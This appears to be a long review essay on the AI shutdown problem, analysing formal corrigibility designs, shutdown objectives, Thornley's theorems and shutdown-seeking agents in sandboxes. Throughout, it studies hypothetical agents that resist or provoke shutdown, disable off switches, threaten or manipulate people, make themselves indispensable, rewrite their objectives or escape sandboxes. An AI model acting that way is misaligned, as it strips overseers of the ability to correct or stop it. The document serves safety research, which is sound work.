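*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) develops a related idea mathematically. It measures the power of a state, roughly, as the average of the best scores an agent could reach from it under many reward functions. A state the agent can never leave has little power, so the argument is relevant to shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that the 2019 paper's claim about "most" reward functions counts the ways of rearranging rewards among states. It argues that the theorem doesn't support a stronger claim, which it calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

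An average over many reward functions is weak evidence about a U_S that people choose because it is unusual. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) acknowledges that assuming money, energy and computing power help with any goal takes quite a bit of idealisation. For example, if the goal is shutdown, large amounts of money do little to help an agent run the one command it needs. People lose the advantage of such a goal if they leave the replacement objective unspecified and the candidates include making staples.

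*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) suggests a way to keep many replacement objectives open with limited preparation. Holtman's earlier penalty made a car factory preserve its ability to build electric cars. The new version adds a penalty term for each objective on a long list, which might include paperclip production or activities outside manufacturing. If each term only requires a minimum level of ability, total preparation is limited.

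That limit grows with the length of the list. In this paper's simulation, the agent has to stop production for a whole step to preserve the electric-car equipment. A factory that ran for 25 steps and had to stop separately for each of 25 products would never build anything. It would stop less often if the list were shorter or if the same equipment served several products. People can also adjust the penalties later through the same terminal they use to change the agent's objective.

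### Armstrong's pre-corriged agent

Armstrong combined the resource-gathering agent with an ordinary one to correct a weakness of indifferent agents. Suppose everyone knows that an agent's objective will be changed tomorrow, and someone offers to take £1,000,000 from it today and return three times as much tomorrow if it is still pursuing U_N. An indifferent agent accepts because a U_N-maximiser would, even though the change means it won't be repaid. People could also buy things from the agent that only tomorrow's objective values, in exchange for things that only today's objective values, then sell them back tomorrow at a premium.

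The "pre-corriged" agent, one prepared in advance for a correction, instead maximises

U = U_N + C × U_R

where C is a constant and U_R is the utility function of a resource-gathering agent. To build U_R, let P(v) be the probability that people will later choose an objective v. Armstrong replaces it with

Q(v) = [P(v) + P(−v)] / 2

so that each objective and its opposite are equally likely. If people are certain to choose staple-making, U_R gives half its weight to making staples and half to destroying them. The agent then gains nothing on U_R by making staples today, but it does gain by keeping steel and machinery that would serve both purposes.

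The constant C sets the weight on U_R relative to U_N, as the ratio q/(1 − q) does. Suppose that money is equally useful to both parts of the utility function and that each extra pound is worth the same as the last. Accepting the offer loses £1 million on U_R. It gains £2 million on U_N if the agent assumes that its objective will stay the same. The agent therefore refuses only if C is above 2, which corresponds to q above two thirds. A smaller C would still prevent worse trades.

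If people may change the objective more than once, the agent applies the same construction backwards, starting from the last change. It uses the formula for that change, treats the resulting combined utility as a possible objective for the change before it, and so on.

Armstrong recognises that Q can be badly wrong. If people are certain to choose one objective, Q can still give a weight of one half to its opposite, which they will never choose. He compares the agent to an investor who wants long-term options on stocks but doesn't want to own them now. Other people value the stocks, so the investor would be foolish to trade them at prices far from the market's. He thinks this reason to stay near market prices, together with general protections against exploitation, might limit the damage.

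The construction is a poor match for a shutdown objective that takes few resources to pursue, because the opposite objective may take a great many. If U_S gives 1 for shutting down and 0 otherwise, its opposite rewards staying on regardless of what anyone does. Half of U_R would then reward the agent for being able to shut down, and the other half for being able to resist shutdown, which could use a great many resources. Armstrong added the opposites to stop the agent from pursuing its future objective too early. lackofcheese's formula doesn't need them for a shutdown, since it already rewards the agent before the button press for a shutdown it could still carry out later.

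### From maximiser to minimiser

Another of Armstrong's designs shows that the cost of preparation can trade off against how readily the agent changes. It turns a U_N-maximiser into a U_N-minimiser at a set time t:

U = (2/ε) × X × U_N − U_N

X is again an event that the agent can't affect, but this time it equals 1 with a very small probability ε and 0 otherwise. Before t, the expected value of (2/ε) × X is 2, so the formula comes to 2U_N − U_N = U_N. At t, the agent almost certainly gets evidence that X is 0. The first term then shrinks and leaves −U_N, so the agent starts minimising U_N.

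The agent will give up some U_N beforehand to be able to minimise well later. To reduce this, Armstrong multiplies the first term by a large number Ω:

U = Ω × (2/ε) × X × U_N − U_N

The maximising case now has about 2Ω times as much influence on the agent's early decisions as the minimising case, so q is about 1/(2Ω + 1). But the first term is harder to remove, because the agent changes only when the probability that X is 1 falls below ε/(2Ω). That takes evidence that is about 2Ω times as likely if X is 0 as if X is 1.

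The table applies this to the one-unit example, assuming that resources are as useful for destroying paperclips as for making them.

| Ω | q | Saved for minimising | Evidence needed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.25% | 20 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0025% | 200 to 1 |

An instrument might always report X = 0 when X is 0, but also report it for one in a hundred cases where X is 1. A report of X = 0 is then 100-to-1 evidence that X is 0. That would change an agent with Ω at 10 but not one with Ω at 100, so Armstrong asks for a very clear event when Ω is large.

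A replacement objective that needs few resources would ease this trade-off. Suppose the final −U_N became + U_S, where U_S is the shutdown objective that needs 1% of the agent's resources. The agent would set aside 1% for any Ω between 1 and about 99, so people could choose Ω based on how much evidence they wanted the change to require. They might prefer a fairly high value, because evidence of only 2 to 1 could easily be misleading.

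The design suits a scheduled change better than a button that people can press. X has to be outside the agent's control, and in Armstrong's example it is outside people's control too. With probability ε, X is 1 and the agent keeps maximising U_N.

### What the agent still gathers for its original objective

A U_S that takes few resources to pursue limits only the agent's preparation for U_S. If U_N is open-ended, the agent still has a reason to gather resources for U_N until the switch.

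The one-unit example hides this because the agent can't obtain more than it starts with. Suppose instead that it can acquire as many units as it likes, and that each one reduces its total expected utility by 0.05. It then gathers these amounts:

| q | Units gathered with open-ended U_S | Units gathered with cheap U_S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 4 |

The cheap objective greatly changes how much the agent spends on preparing when the agent already gives most of its weight to U_S, but hardly changes it when the weight on U_S is 0.2. In every case with the cheap objective, all but 0.01 units of that spending is for U_N.

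If there were no charge for acquiring resources, the agent would have no reason to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that adding options never lowers the best value an agent can reach, provided the old options stay available at no extra charge and keep their value. The paper stresses that real acquisition takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response. The charge of 0.05 is a crude stand-in for these drawbacks. They might keep an agent's holdings modest, but a more capable agent may well find ways to reduce them.

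The replacement objective matters again once people press the button. A staple-maker would use all 50 units, whereas an agent whose U_S takes few resources to pursue would need only its small reserve. This helps only if people press the button before the agent's gathering has done serious harm, and such a U_S doesn't give them more time to do so.

People could also make U_N easy to satisfy with few resources, for example by asking for 100 paperclips instead of as many as possible. With a suitable penalty or cut-off in both objectives, the agent would then have little reason to gather resources before or after the switch. However, its owners would get only 100 paperclips.

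## Stating shutdown as an objective

These calculations gave a successful shutdown a value of 1 without defining success. Formal models often do the same. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, represents shutdown by a single variable, which is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. This is reasonable for a program that runs on one computer and has interacted little with the outside world. Soares and colleagues imagine such a program saving itself to disk and then turning off the power. They find it harder to say what an agent should do if it has started constructing a building. Stopping all its heavy machinery at once may hurt people nearby, but taking down everything it has started to build would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

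Arbital describes in words a shutdown objective under which the agent halts its current tasks in a way that minimises their further impact, then enters a state where it no longer optimises and its decisions have little effect. This is a sensible aim, but "minimises" doesn't specify when the agent has done enough, which was also the problem for the agent that had to paint one car pink and change as little else as possible. People who want the agent to keep only a small reserve need to word the objective so that it has a definite end.

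### What cutting the power leaves behind

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the simple case for an off switch depends on people being able to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a fuller procedure that also cancels delegated and scheduled work, hands over any service that has to continue, and checks for anything that could restart. Even this procedure may not be able to undo what the agent has already done to other people's systems.

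Successors are the most familiar problem. To stop one, the agent needs a record of it and a working way to stop it, and both are easiest to add when the agent builds it. The work grows with the number of successors and stays limited if that number does. However, if an agent builds 50 successors and each builds 50 more, there are 2,550 programs to track.

Shutting down copies on other machines adds the same kind of work, as long as U_S covers only the copies that the agent made or ordered. A broader wording, such as "no copy of me is running anywhere", would also cover backups that the operators made and copies that thieves took. The agent would then have a reason to search other people's computers, and the search would have no clear limit because the agent could never be certain that it had found every copy. It therefore seems better to leave stolen copies for people to deal with.

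Stopping unfinished physical work takes materials and time. A reactor full of hot chemicals, for example, needs a certain amount of cooling water. The resources needed are bounded for any given plant but grow with its size. An agent with an open-ended U_N may keep expanding its operations, and the reserve it needs for shutdown then grows in proportion. The shutdown instruction is also hard to word. Soares and colleagues warn that any shutdown policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials seems open to solutions that satisfy the instruction while defeating its purpose. For example, the agent could pour a tank of solvent into a river.

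The agent may also have made promises to other people, such as orders it has not yet fulfilled. Giving the operators a list of these orders takes almost no effort, whereas fulfilling them might take years. An agent that had to fulfil them first could also postpone its shutdown indefinitely by signing long contracts. U_S should therefore reward handing over the list. Some customers can't wait, such as a hospital that depends on the plant for oxygen, and Lu says that a trusted replacement must take over such a service before the agent stops. Someone has to keep that replacement ready for as long as the agent runs, so the resources needed are bounded per day but have no fixed total.

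### A chemical plant with 50 subsystems

In a made-up example, an agent runs a chemical plant through 50 subsystems, each controlled by a program the agent started. Of the programs, 38 can stop at any time. Another ten control reactors that need six hours to cool, and the last two run the cooling pumps and the ventilation, which must keep working while the reactors cool.

| Wording of U_S | What the agent has to prepare | What someone has to judge | What can still go wrong |
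|---|---|---|---|
| "This process halts" | One command | Which process is the agent | All 50 programs run on without supervision |
| "No process I started is running" | A record of all 50 programs and a way to stop each | What counts as a process, and as starting one | The cooling pumps stop while the reactors are hot |
| "The plant is left safe" | Stop mechanisms, cooling water, backup power, a stopping order and an operator who can take over | What counts as safe, for whom and for how long | The agent satisfies the wording in a harmful way, or never finishes making the plant safer |

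The tests by Biyani and colleagues record whether an agent halts or continues its task, so they measure something close to "This process halts." An agent could pass such a test while leaving the whole plant running.

The number of units needed rises sharply when every program has to stop. In the halving example, 7 units made a single shutdown 99% reliable. If each of the 50 programs has its own stop mechanism of that kind, and the mechanisms fail independently, a 99% chance that all of them work takes 13 units per program, or 650 in total.

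How U_S scores partial success also matters. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit and a reward of 1 only if every program stops, the agent uses 9 units on each mechanism, or 450 in total, and has a 91% chance of stopping everything. If it instead receives 0.02 for each program that stops, it uses only 4 units on each mechanism and leaves about three programs running on average. Partial credit makes the reserve smaller, but one of those three might be the program people most wanted to stop.

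Stopping everything could also be more dangerous than a bare halt, which leaves the pumps on. The objective "the plant is left safe" avoids this danger, but the resources it requires depend on how long the plant must stay safe. If the pumps and the ventilation each use 1 unit per hour, the six hours of cooling would take 12 units, while a year would take 17,520. Ending the agent's responsibility when a human operator accepts control keeps the total bounded.

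Engineers could replace the word "safe" with a checklist: every reactor below 40 °C and at normal pressure, every tank closed, an operator in charge. The agent can finish a checklist, but it might lower the pressure by venting the reactors into the air. Engineers could instead ask for whatever a competent engineer would consider safe, which covers more cases. But this gives the agent a reason to influence the engineer, and the agent could always use more resources to reduce some remaining hazard.

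Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want an agent to behave differently depending on the situation. A planned maintenance stop can allow six hours for cooling. If people press the button because the agent itself has become dangerous, waiting six hours would leave it in charge of a chemical plant. If the agent had prepared the ten reactor controllers and the two support programs to finish the cooling on their own, it could halt immediately. The objective's wording would then have to exempt those 12 programs by name. They should be simple enough for people to check, since they would be the only programs still running.

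The word "started" is another weak point because it wouldn't cover a program that the agent persuaded an operator to launch. Changing "started" to "caused" would include that program but might also include everyone the plant has hired. Holtman had the same trouble deciding whether a hobby club counted as a subagent.

### Allowing a restart

People often shut a system down so that they can repair it and start it again. Formal models tend to leave out the repair and restart. For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models shutdown as permanent. The suggestions below are therefore based on the wording of U_S, and nobody seems to have tested them.

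Suppose U_S is 1 if the agent stays off for good and 0 otherwise, and there is a 90% chance that people will restart it. Simply halting has an expected utility of 0.1. If the agent first erases its files and burns out its computers, reducing the chance of a restart to 10%, its expected utility rises to 0.9. Erasing files takes few resources, so an objective that requires few resources can still give the agent a strong reason to make repair impossible. If people could rebuild it from backups, the agent would also gain by controlling those people, which could take unlimited resources.

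The simplest change is to give U_S a deadline. For example, it could depend only on whether any listed program is running one hour after the order. People can then restart the agent in the second hour without lowering its score.

People might also need a restart within the first hour, for instance if a reactor starts to overheat. If an early restart counted as a failure, the agent would have a reason to prevent one, and if it counted as a full success, the agent would have a reason to talk people into one whenever shutting down was difficult. A better rule might freeze the score when people order the restart, so that the agent gets credit only for what it has stopped by then.

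A deadline also creates a gap, because an agent can shut down in time and restart later. Engineers often install a watchdog, a small program that restarts the main one after a crash. An agent that puts most of its weight on U_N has a good reason to install one too, because crashes reduce production. If the watchdog waits two hours before acting, the agent passes the check after one hour and then restarts without anyone's permission. Lu describes a similar case, in which a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task. The wording should therefore count scheduled tasks, and anything else set to start by itself, as still running. This requires preparing a list of those tasks and a way to cancel them.

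Another reason to have a deadline is that people can check it. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility. Over a limited number of steps, people can check this efficiently if they accept a small chance of error. This makes "nothing on this list starts within a week" a more practical requirement than "nothing ever starts again".

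With a deadline, the agent's objective no longer depends on whether it can be restarted, so the agent might cut the power carelessly and corrupt its own files. Rewarding the agent for writing its files to disk, as suggested earlier, would help if the deadline also applied to that reward.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023) ask in *Human Control* what conditions a shutdown must meet for people to benefit from being able to order one. Their model has the same three steps as the button model, plus a separate variable that records whether the agent and all its subagents have shut down. An agent can therefore choose to obey and still fail to shut down completely, because subagents it built earlier are still running.

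Let W be how well things turn out for the people, with 0 as a neutral level, and let W_off be what W would be if the agent and its subagents shut down. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- Obedience means that a request leads to a shutdown with probability 1. This is a condition on do(request), so it also covers requests that people would never normally make.
- Vigilance means that people request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect W_off to be higher than W.
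- Caution means that the expected value of W_off is at least 0.

They call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that people are vigilant.

The paper's running example is a chatbot that tries to keep a person talking. The conversation is equally likely to benefit or harm the person. If it continues, W is 1 for a person who benefits and −1 for a person who is harmed. If the bot shuts down, W is 0. A bot that follows instructions and doesn't manipulate the person gets an average W of 0.5. Obedience alone isn't enough, because a manipulative bot might make everyone who benefits ask it to stop and everyone who is harmed ask it to continue. If it then obeyed, W would average −0.5.

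A bot that manipulates people in this way and then does the opposite of what they ask also achieves 0.5. Carey and Everitt call this bot shutdown aligned because it shuts down when it should, and they prove that any cautious shutdown-aligned agent also benefits people. But the person has no control over this bot, and it would do badly if the person's only wish were for it to obey.

### Why shutting down has to be harmless

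Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent is shutdown instructable, the expected value of W is at least 0. The proof divides situations by what people know when they decide whether to make a request. If continuing looks worse than a shutdown, vigilance means that they request one and obedience means that it happens, so they get W_off. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as a shutdown on average. Putting these together,

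E[W] ≥ E[W_off]

and caution then guarantees that E[W_off] is at least 0.

Without caution, the proof shows only that people do no worse than if they had shut the agent down, which may be a weak guarantee. Suppose the agent has rebuilt the chemical plant so that nobody else can run it. Shutting it down now would cause an accident worth −100, while leaving it on is worth −50. Vigilant people leave it on, so the agent never receives an order it could disobey. The inequality holds, since −50 is greater than −100, but the people are worse off than if they had never installed the agent. Carey and Everitt added caution to prevent an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

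Caution, however, depends on the average outcome. If a shutdown is worth 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −50 in the other, its expected value is 0.49 and the agent counts as cautious. People who run chemical plants would presumably also want a limit on the worst case.

Vigilance is the most demanding of the three conditions. People have to estimate how the agent will behave, including after they decide to leave it on, and correctly judge when to stop it. They could satisfy the condition by always requesting a shutdown, but then the agent would be useless. Carey and Everitt note that people who know more about what the agent will do can remain vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

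The theorem also requires obedience with probability 1, which no finite reserve can achieve if each unit only halves the chance of failure. The proof can still work with a small chance of failure. Suppose the agent fails to carry out a needed shutdown with probability 1 in 512, the rate given earlier for nine units, and a failure makes W at most 1,000 points lower than W_off. People then lose at most about 2 points on average, so the result still holds if the expected value of W_off is at least 2.

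Carey and Everitt analyse Taylor's design, in which the agent gives weight to both objectives but ignores its influence on the button. Their U_S subtracts a large amount, k, if the agent or any subagent is still running, which is nearly "no process I started is running". They prove that, for a large enough k, the design produces a shutdown instructable agent if the agent has an obedient way of acting and its best way of acting already ensures vigilance and caution. They therefore assume that shutdown is harmless, and this U_S does nothing to make it so. In the plant, such an agent would have no reason to keep the pumps on.

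Programmers would have to put caution into U_S or a separate constraint. This is difficult because caution refers to W, and if they could write W down, they could simply tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects as a partial substitute, because these don't require full knowledge of what people value. Such a penalty might discourage an agent from rebuilding a plant around itself, but would probably also discourage some useful rebuilding.

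### Corrigible agents that do harm

Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, and vice versa. The proof uses a one-round game in which an assistant can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or turn the assistant off.

In the proof's first example, the action is worth −2 and a shutdown is worth −1. The assistant proposes the action truthfully and waits for the person, who approves everything. The assistant has satisfied every condition for corrigibility that applies in a single round, but the outcome is worth −2. In the second example, the action is worth a small positive amount and a shutdown is worth 0. The assistant disables the switch without telling the person, then takes the action. People benefit even though the assistant didn't defer to anyone.

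This doesn't contradict Carey and Everitt, because the person in the first example isn't vigilant and the shutdown isn't harmless. Changing these features separately shows that the guarantee needs both a vigilant person and a harmless shutdown. Only the top left result below is Nayebi's.

| | Shutdown worth −1 | Shutdown worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves everything | −2 | −2 |
| The person is vigilant | −1 | 0 |

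A vigilant person can only choose the better of two outcomes, so if both are bad, the result is bad. A harmless shutdown helps only if someone orders it.

Nayebi then proves that a particular agent design with several ranked objectives benefits people on average if vigilance and caution hold. The proof relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem but assumes that the person is vigilant, whereas their definition makes the agent responsible for ensuring that they are. Nayebi's version of caution is also weaker in that it measures the value of a shutdown in the starting situation, while theirs accounts for what the agent has done since.

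This difference matters in the chemical plant. On the first day, the old operators are still there, so the owners can stop the agent without disrupting the plant. Two years later the operators may have retired, and there may be no one left who knows how the reactors behave. Checking only the first day would miss this. The owners could instead hold regular drills in which they stop the agent and run the plant without it for a day, though they would have to pay operators to stay in practice.

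## Whether an easily met objective makes the agent seek the change

An agent can be almost certain of achieving a shutdown that takes few resources, whereas its original job may be difficult and may fail. If it compares the two, it might prefer the switch and try to bring it about, for instance by alarming people until they press the button. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent can achieve U_S almost fully and with near certainty.
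2. It expects to fall well short of full success on U_N.
3. The switch therefore offers a higher score than carrying on.
4. The agent's total score depends on which objective ends up in force.
5. The agent can make a press more likely at a cost smaller than the gain.

The higher score in step 3 doesn't follow from the first two steps, because an objective that takes few resources can still be worth little next to U_N. As with the simplest rule, an agent that expects 0.6 from its job has a reason to seek a shutdown worth 1 but to block the button if shutdown is worth 0.2, even though both shutdowns take the same resources. The argument is strongest when both objectives run from 0 to 1, because a shutdown usually comes close to its best conceivable result and an ambitious job rarely does.

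Needing few resources does affect which agents feel the attraction. Suppose each unit of resources makes one paperclip or one staple, worth 0.01 either way, and compare a staple-making U_S with the shutdown in which each unit halves the chance of failure:

| Units the agent controls | Score from U_N | Score if U_S is staple-making | Score if U_S is the halving shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
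| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | almost 1 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 5.00 | almost 1 |

The agent has no reason to seek or avoid a switch to staples only because the two products happen to cost and score the same. It would seek the shutdown while it controls fewer than 100 units and avoid the shutdown once it controls more than 100.

Thorstad drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage such a request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the requirement and rules out both blocking a shutdown and causing one, as separate actions. Thorstad's point about catastrophes is sound, but it doesn't apply to the agent in the table, which seeks shutdown when paperclip-making is going badly. That agent could do far more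 harm with 500 units, and by then it resists shutdown.

### Thornley's three theorems

An agent doesn't have to be an expected utility maximiser to behave like this. Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these actions change the odds of a press and nothing else. If the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

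- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects that it values equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a gamble between them that gives A better odds.

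In the proof, all three actions lead to the same two prospects, pressed and unpressed, with different probabilities. The agent picks the action that makes its preferred prospect most likely.

This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences don't depend on what other options are available, that they are transitive, as in the fifth condition above, and that they are complete, meaning that the agent ranks any two prospects or is indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between A and B and prefers C to A, it must also prefer C to B.

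Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its life is short if people press its shutdown button early and long otherwise, and in either case it finds between zero and five facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding more facts to finding fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either that the button is pressed or that it isn't.

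Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each fact it finds and a fixed 3 points for shutdown. It seeks shutdown when it expects to find fewer than three more facts, resists when it expects more than three, and is neutral only when it expects exactly three. A U_S that takes few resources to pursue gives a nearly fixed score, since its value hardly changes once the agent has its small reserve. Making U_S easier or harder to pursue therefore doesn't make the agent neutral.

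Tampering takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its job, which might help deter it, but the Third Theorem limits how far anyone can rely on this. It keeps the Second Theorem's conditions and adds that the agent is indifferent between two lives in which it achieves the same amount at each step and people press the button at the same time. An agent patient enough to give up something now for more later will then, in some cases, also make early sacrifices to prevent or cause a press. A more patient agent will sacrifice more.

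In Thornley's illustration, the agent would give up finding 50 facts in the first step to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 in the second. A large reward for shutdown creates the opposite problem. Suppose an agent can find 50 facts in each of two steps, shutdown earns 200 points, and provoking people into pressing the button takes the whole first step. The agent would earn 100 points by working through both steps and 200 by provoking people, so it spends the first step provoking them instead of finding facts.

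### How the designs avoid the attraction

Thornley treats the conditions as a checklist, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of them. Most of the designs described earlier either do this or fall outside the theorems' setting. According to Thornley, utility indifference breaks the condition that preferences don't depend on which other options are available. lackofcheese's formula seems to break it too, since the score after a press includes the best U_N the agent could have reached instead. Taylor's agent and Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents are outside the theorems' setting, because they plan as though their actions couldn't change the probability of a press.

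These designs answer the objection that an easily met U_S attracts the agent. That attraction arises only if the agent gets credit for U_S only after a press. Under lackofcheese's formula, the agent gets credit for an easy shutdown whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has a reason to keep shutdown easy but no reason to get people to order it. Nayebi ranks leaving the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged above doing the job, though an agent that keeps shutdown possible can still provoke an order.

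A more direct approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent trained not to block a person's path to the button might learn to avoid only that method, and could still hide its behaviour, make threats or build a decoy button. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it when tampering offers an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Both doubts apply equally to an agent that wants people to press the button.

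Making the agent impatient would limit what it sacrifices to control the button, but would also make it less useful. Thornley instead proposes training agents with incomplete preferences.

### An agent that values its future objectives

Some designs make the attraction stronger. In the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's theory of choice, people whose values may change weigh what they value now together with what they will value later. In a separate draft, Simon Goldstein adapts the theory to AI agents and calls the result utility aggregation. The agent scores an action by a weighted average of its present objective and the objective it would have afterwards.

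In his example, an agent has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 point under U_N. It can make 500 more, or become a staple-maker and make 500 staples, each worth 10 points under U_S. An ordinary paperclip-maximiser would score 1,000 points by continuing and 500 by changing, so it resists the change. The aggregating agent, weighting U_N and U_S equally, gives the change a score of (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, so it welcomes the change.

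Unfortunately, the agent would welcome a change to 100 points per staple even more. This gives it a reason to rewrite its own objective, or to talk people into rewriting it, so that the same work earns more points. A U_S that gave a million points for one shutdown command would be more tempting still. Here the first two steps of the objection do apply, and the agent seeks out objectives it can easily satisfy.

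Goldstein considers two penalties. One, following Pettigrew, gives a future objective less weight as its values grow. At 10 points per staple, the agent is neutral about the change if the weight on U_S is 1/9, because 500 × 8/9 + 5,000 × 1/9 = 1,000. At 100 points per staple, the weight must be 1/99. This removes the gain from inflated scores, but the neutral weight also depends on how many paperclips and staples the agent could make. If its paperclip machine breaks and it can make only 200 more, the agent seeks the change again at a weight of 1/9. The weight therefore needs constant adjustment, much like the shutdown payoff in the button model.

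The other penalty is for effort, which Goldstein suggests measuring by the computation an action uses. The agent judges an action by the weighted average if its effort is below some threshold, and by U_N alone if it is above. Accepting a change that people offer takes little effort, so the agent accepts. Spending months persuading people to offer one takes a lot, so the agent counts only the lost paperclips and doesn't try.

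The threshold allows what Goldstein calls low-grade manipulation, a steady series of small actions that each make a change slightly more likely. He would combine the two penalties, so that the small gain from each action doesn't outweigh even a small penalty, and limit the total effort of a series. He also argues that looking for ways around the threshold itself takes effort. This might restrain a weak agent, but a more capable one could presumably write a persuasive message with very little computation.

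An effort threshold would work well with a U_S that needs only a small reserve. If preparing for the switch takes more effort than the threshold allows, the agent judges the preparation by U_N alone and skips it. Setting aside nine units for a shutdown might stay below the threshold, but hoarding steel to make staples would exceed it.

### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent will be attracted to an easy shutdown, and they try to use that attraction. They would make shutdown the agent's only final goal, then block it with barriers that people remove once the agent has done its work. For example, people worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks. The agent would do the tasks unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and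 switch itself off.

They claim three benefits:

- Developers have some idea of how to train such a goal. They can put a shutdown button in the training environment and give the agent a large reward for pressing it, whatever job they have in mind for it later.
- The agent has less reason to pursue dangerous sub-goals, since shutdown is easy to reach.
- The goal acts as a tripwire. If the agent develops a dangerous ability, it uses the ability to shut down, which stops it and alerts people to the problem.

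The training may give the agent the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the agent might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and then disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another problem, in which an agent confuses useful steps towards its goal with the goal itself and treats each step as a reward. An agent trained to shut down may then stay on indefinitely to keep taking steps towards shutdown.

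The barriers also weaken the second benefit. Shutdown takes one command when the button is within reach, but if the button is in a safe, the agent must first get the safe opened, which it might do by completing work, hacking or frightening people. The agent will use the easiest route, so if the job takes 100 units of effort and frightening people takes 20, it will frighten people. Goldstein and Robinson say that doing what people ask should ideally be the easiest path to shutdown. This seems achievable for small jobs, but a job like several years of scientific research takes far more effort than most ways of causing alarm.

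This is a version of Soares and colleagues' objection that an agent seeking its own shutdown will manipulate people. Goldstein and Robinson separate two worries. The manipulation might harm people, or it might succeed so often that people keep shutting the agent down and get little work from it. They make several replies:

- Failures end in a shutdown, so people can learn from them. If an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, they can change the next version so that this pays less than doing the work.
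- People could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown. They would cut the agent's computing power until it can't manipulate anyone but is still just about running, so misbehaving would delay the shutdown it wants.
- To make the objection decisive, someone would have to show that no set of barriers can work. Goldstein and Robinson don't rule this out for superintelligent agents, but doubt that such an argument would be easy to make.
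- Developers could use shutdown-seeking agents to test their methods, then give the agents they release some other goal. The released agents would have no reason to provoke a shutdown, but would also lack the tripwire.

Learning from failure works when an agent produces disturbing pictures, but not when it poisons a water supply to get itself switched off. A shutdown-seeker's threats are also harder to deter than other agents' threats. If an agent that makes staples threatens to blow up a building unless it gets a factory, people will try to switch it off, which it wants to avoid. If a shutdown-seeker threatens to blow up a building unless it is switched off, switching it off gives it what it demanded. People could promise to give in at once so that the agent never needs to carry out a threat, but it could then make threats as soon as it starts running and never do any work.

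Goldstein and Robinson admit that their agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because removing it would make the agent less likely to shut down. This makes the agent a poor fit for people who want to keep changing its objective.

### Shutdown first, work second

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a version closer to a switch. The agent's primary goal (U_S) is to shut down quickly and gracefully. If it can't, its secondary goal (U_N) is to do its job.

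Conitzer puts the agent inside two nested sandboxes, enclosures that limit what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Any ability that would worry people should also be enough to escape the inner sandbox. If they fear unrestricted access to the web, for example, they could tell the agent about a public website and shut the agent down as soon as anyone visits the site. If they fear manipulation, they could use puzzles about how other people think, as long as these are easier to solve than manipulating a real person.

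This is meant to keep shutdown easy for the agents that could do the most harm. It is a real improvement on the agent that resists shutdown once it has 500 units of resources, but it depends on people correctly listing the dangerous abilities and setting the difficulty of each exit. An agent that can manipulate people but can't solve the puzzles would still be inside, and it would have a strong reason to manipulate someone into letting it out.

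Conitzer lists several other ways for the design to fail:

- The agent might delay its shutdown while it makes the world more favourable to its plan, or start other AI systems to check that it has really gone.
- An agent whose goal is to press the button might press it without shutting down, while one whose goal is to shut down might find a destructive way to do it. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the agent must shut itself down by pressing the button.
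- Earlier training to complete every objective might lead the agent to finish the secondary job first, even though its instructions put shutdown ahead of it.
- People might respond to each unwanted shutdown by making the inner sandbox stronger, until an agent can do serious harm without being able to leave it.
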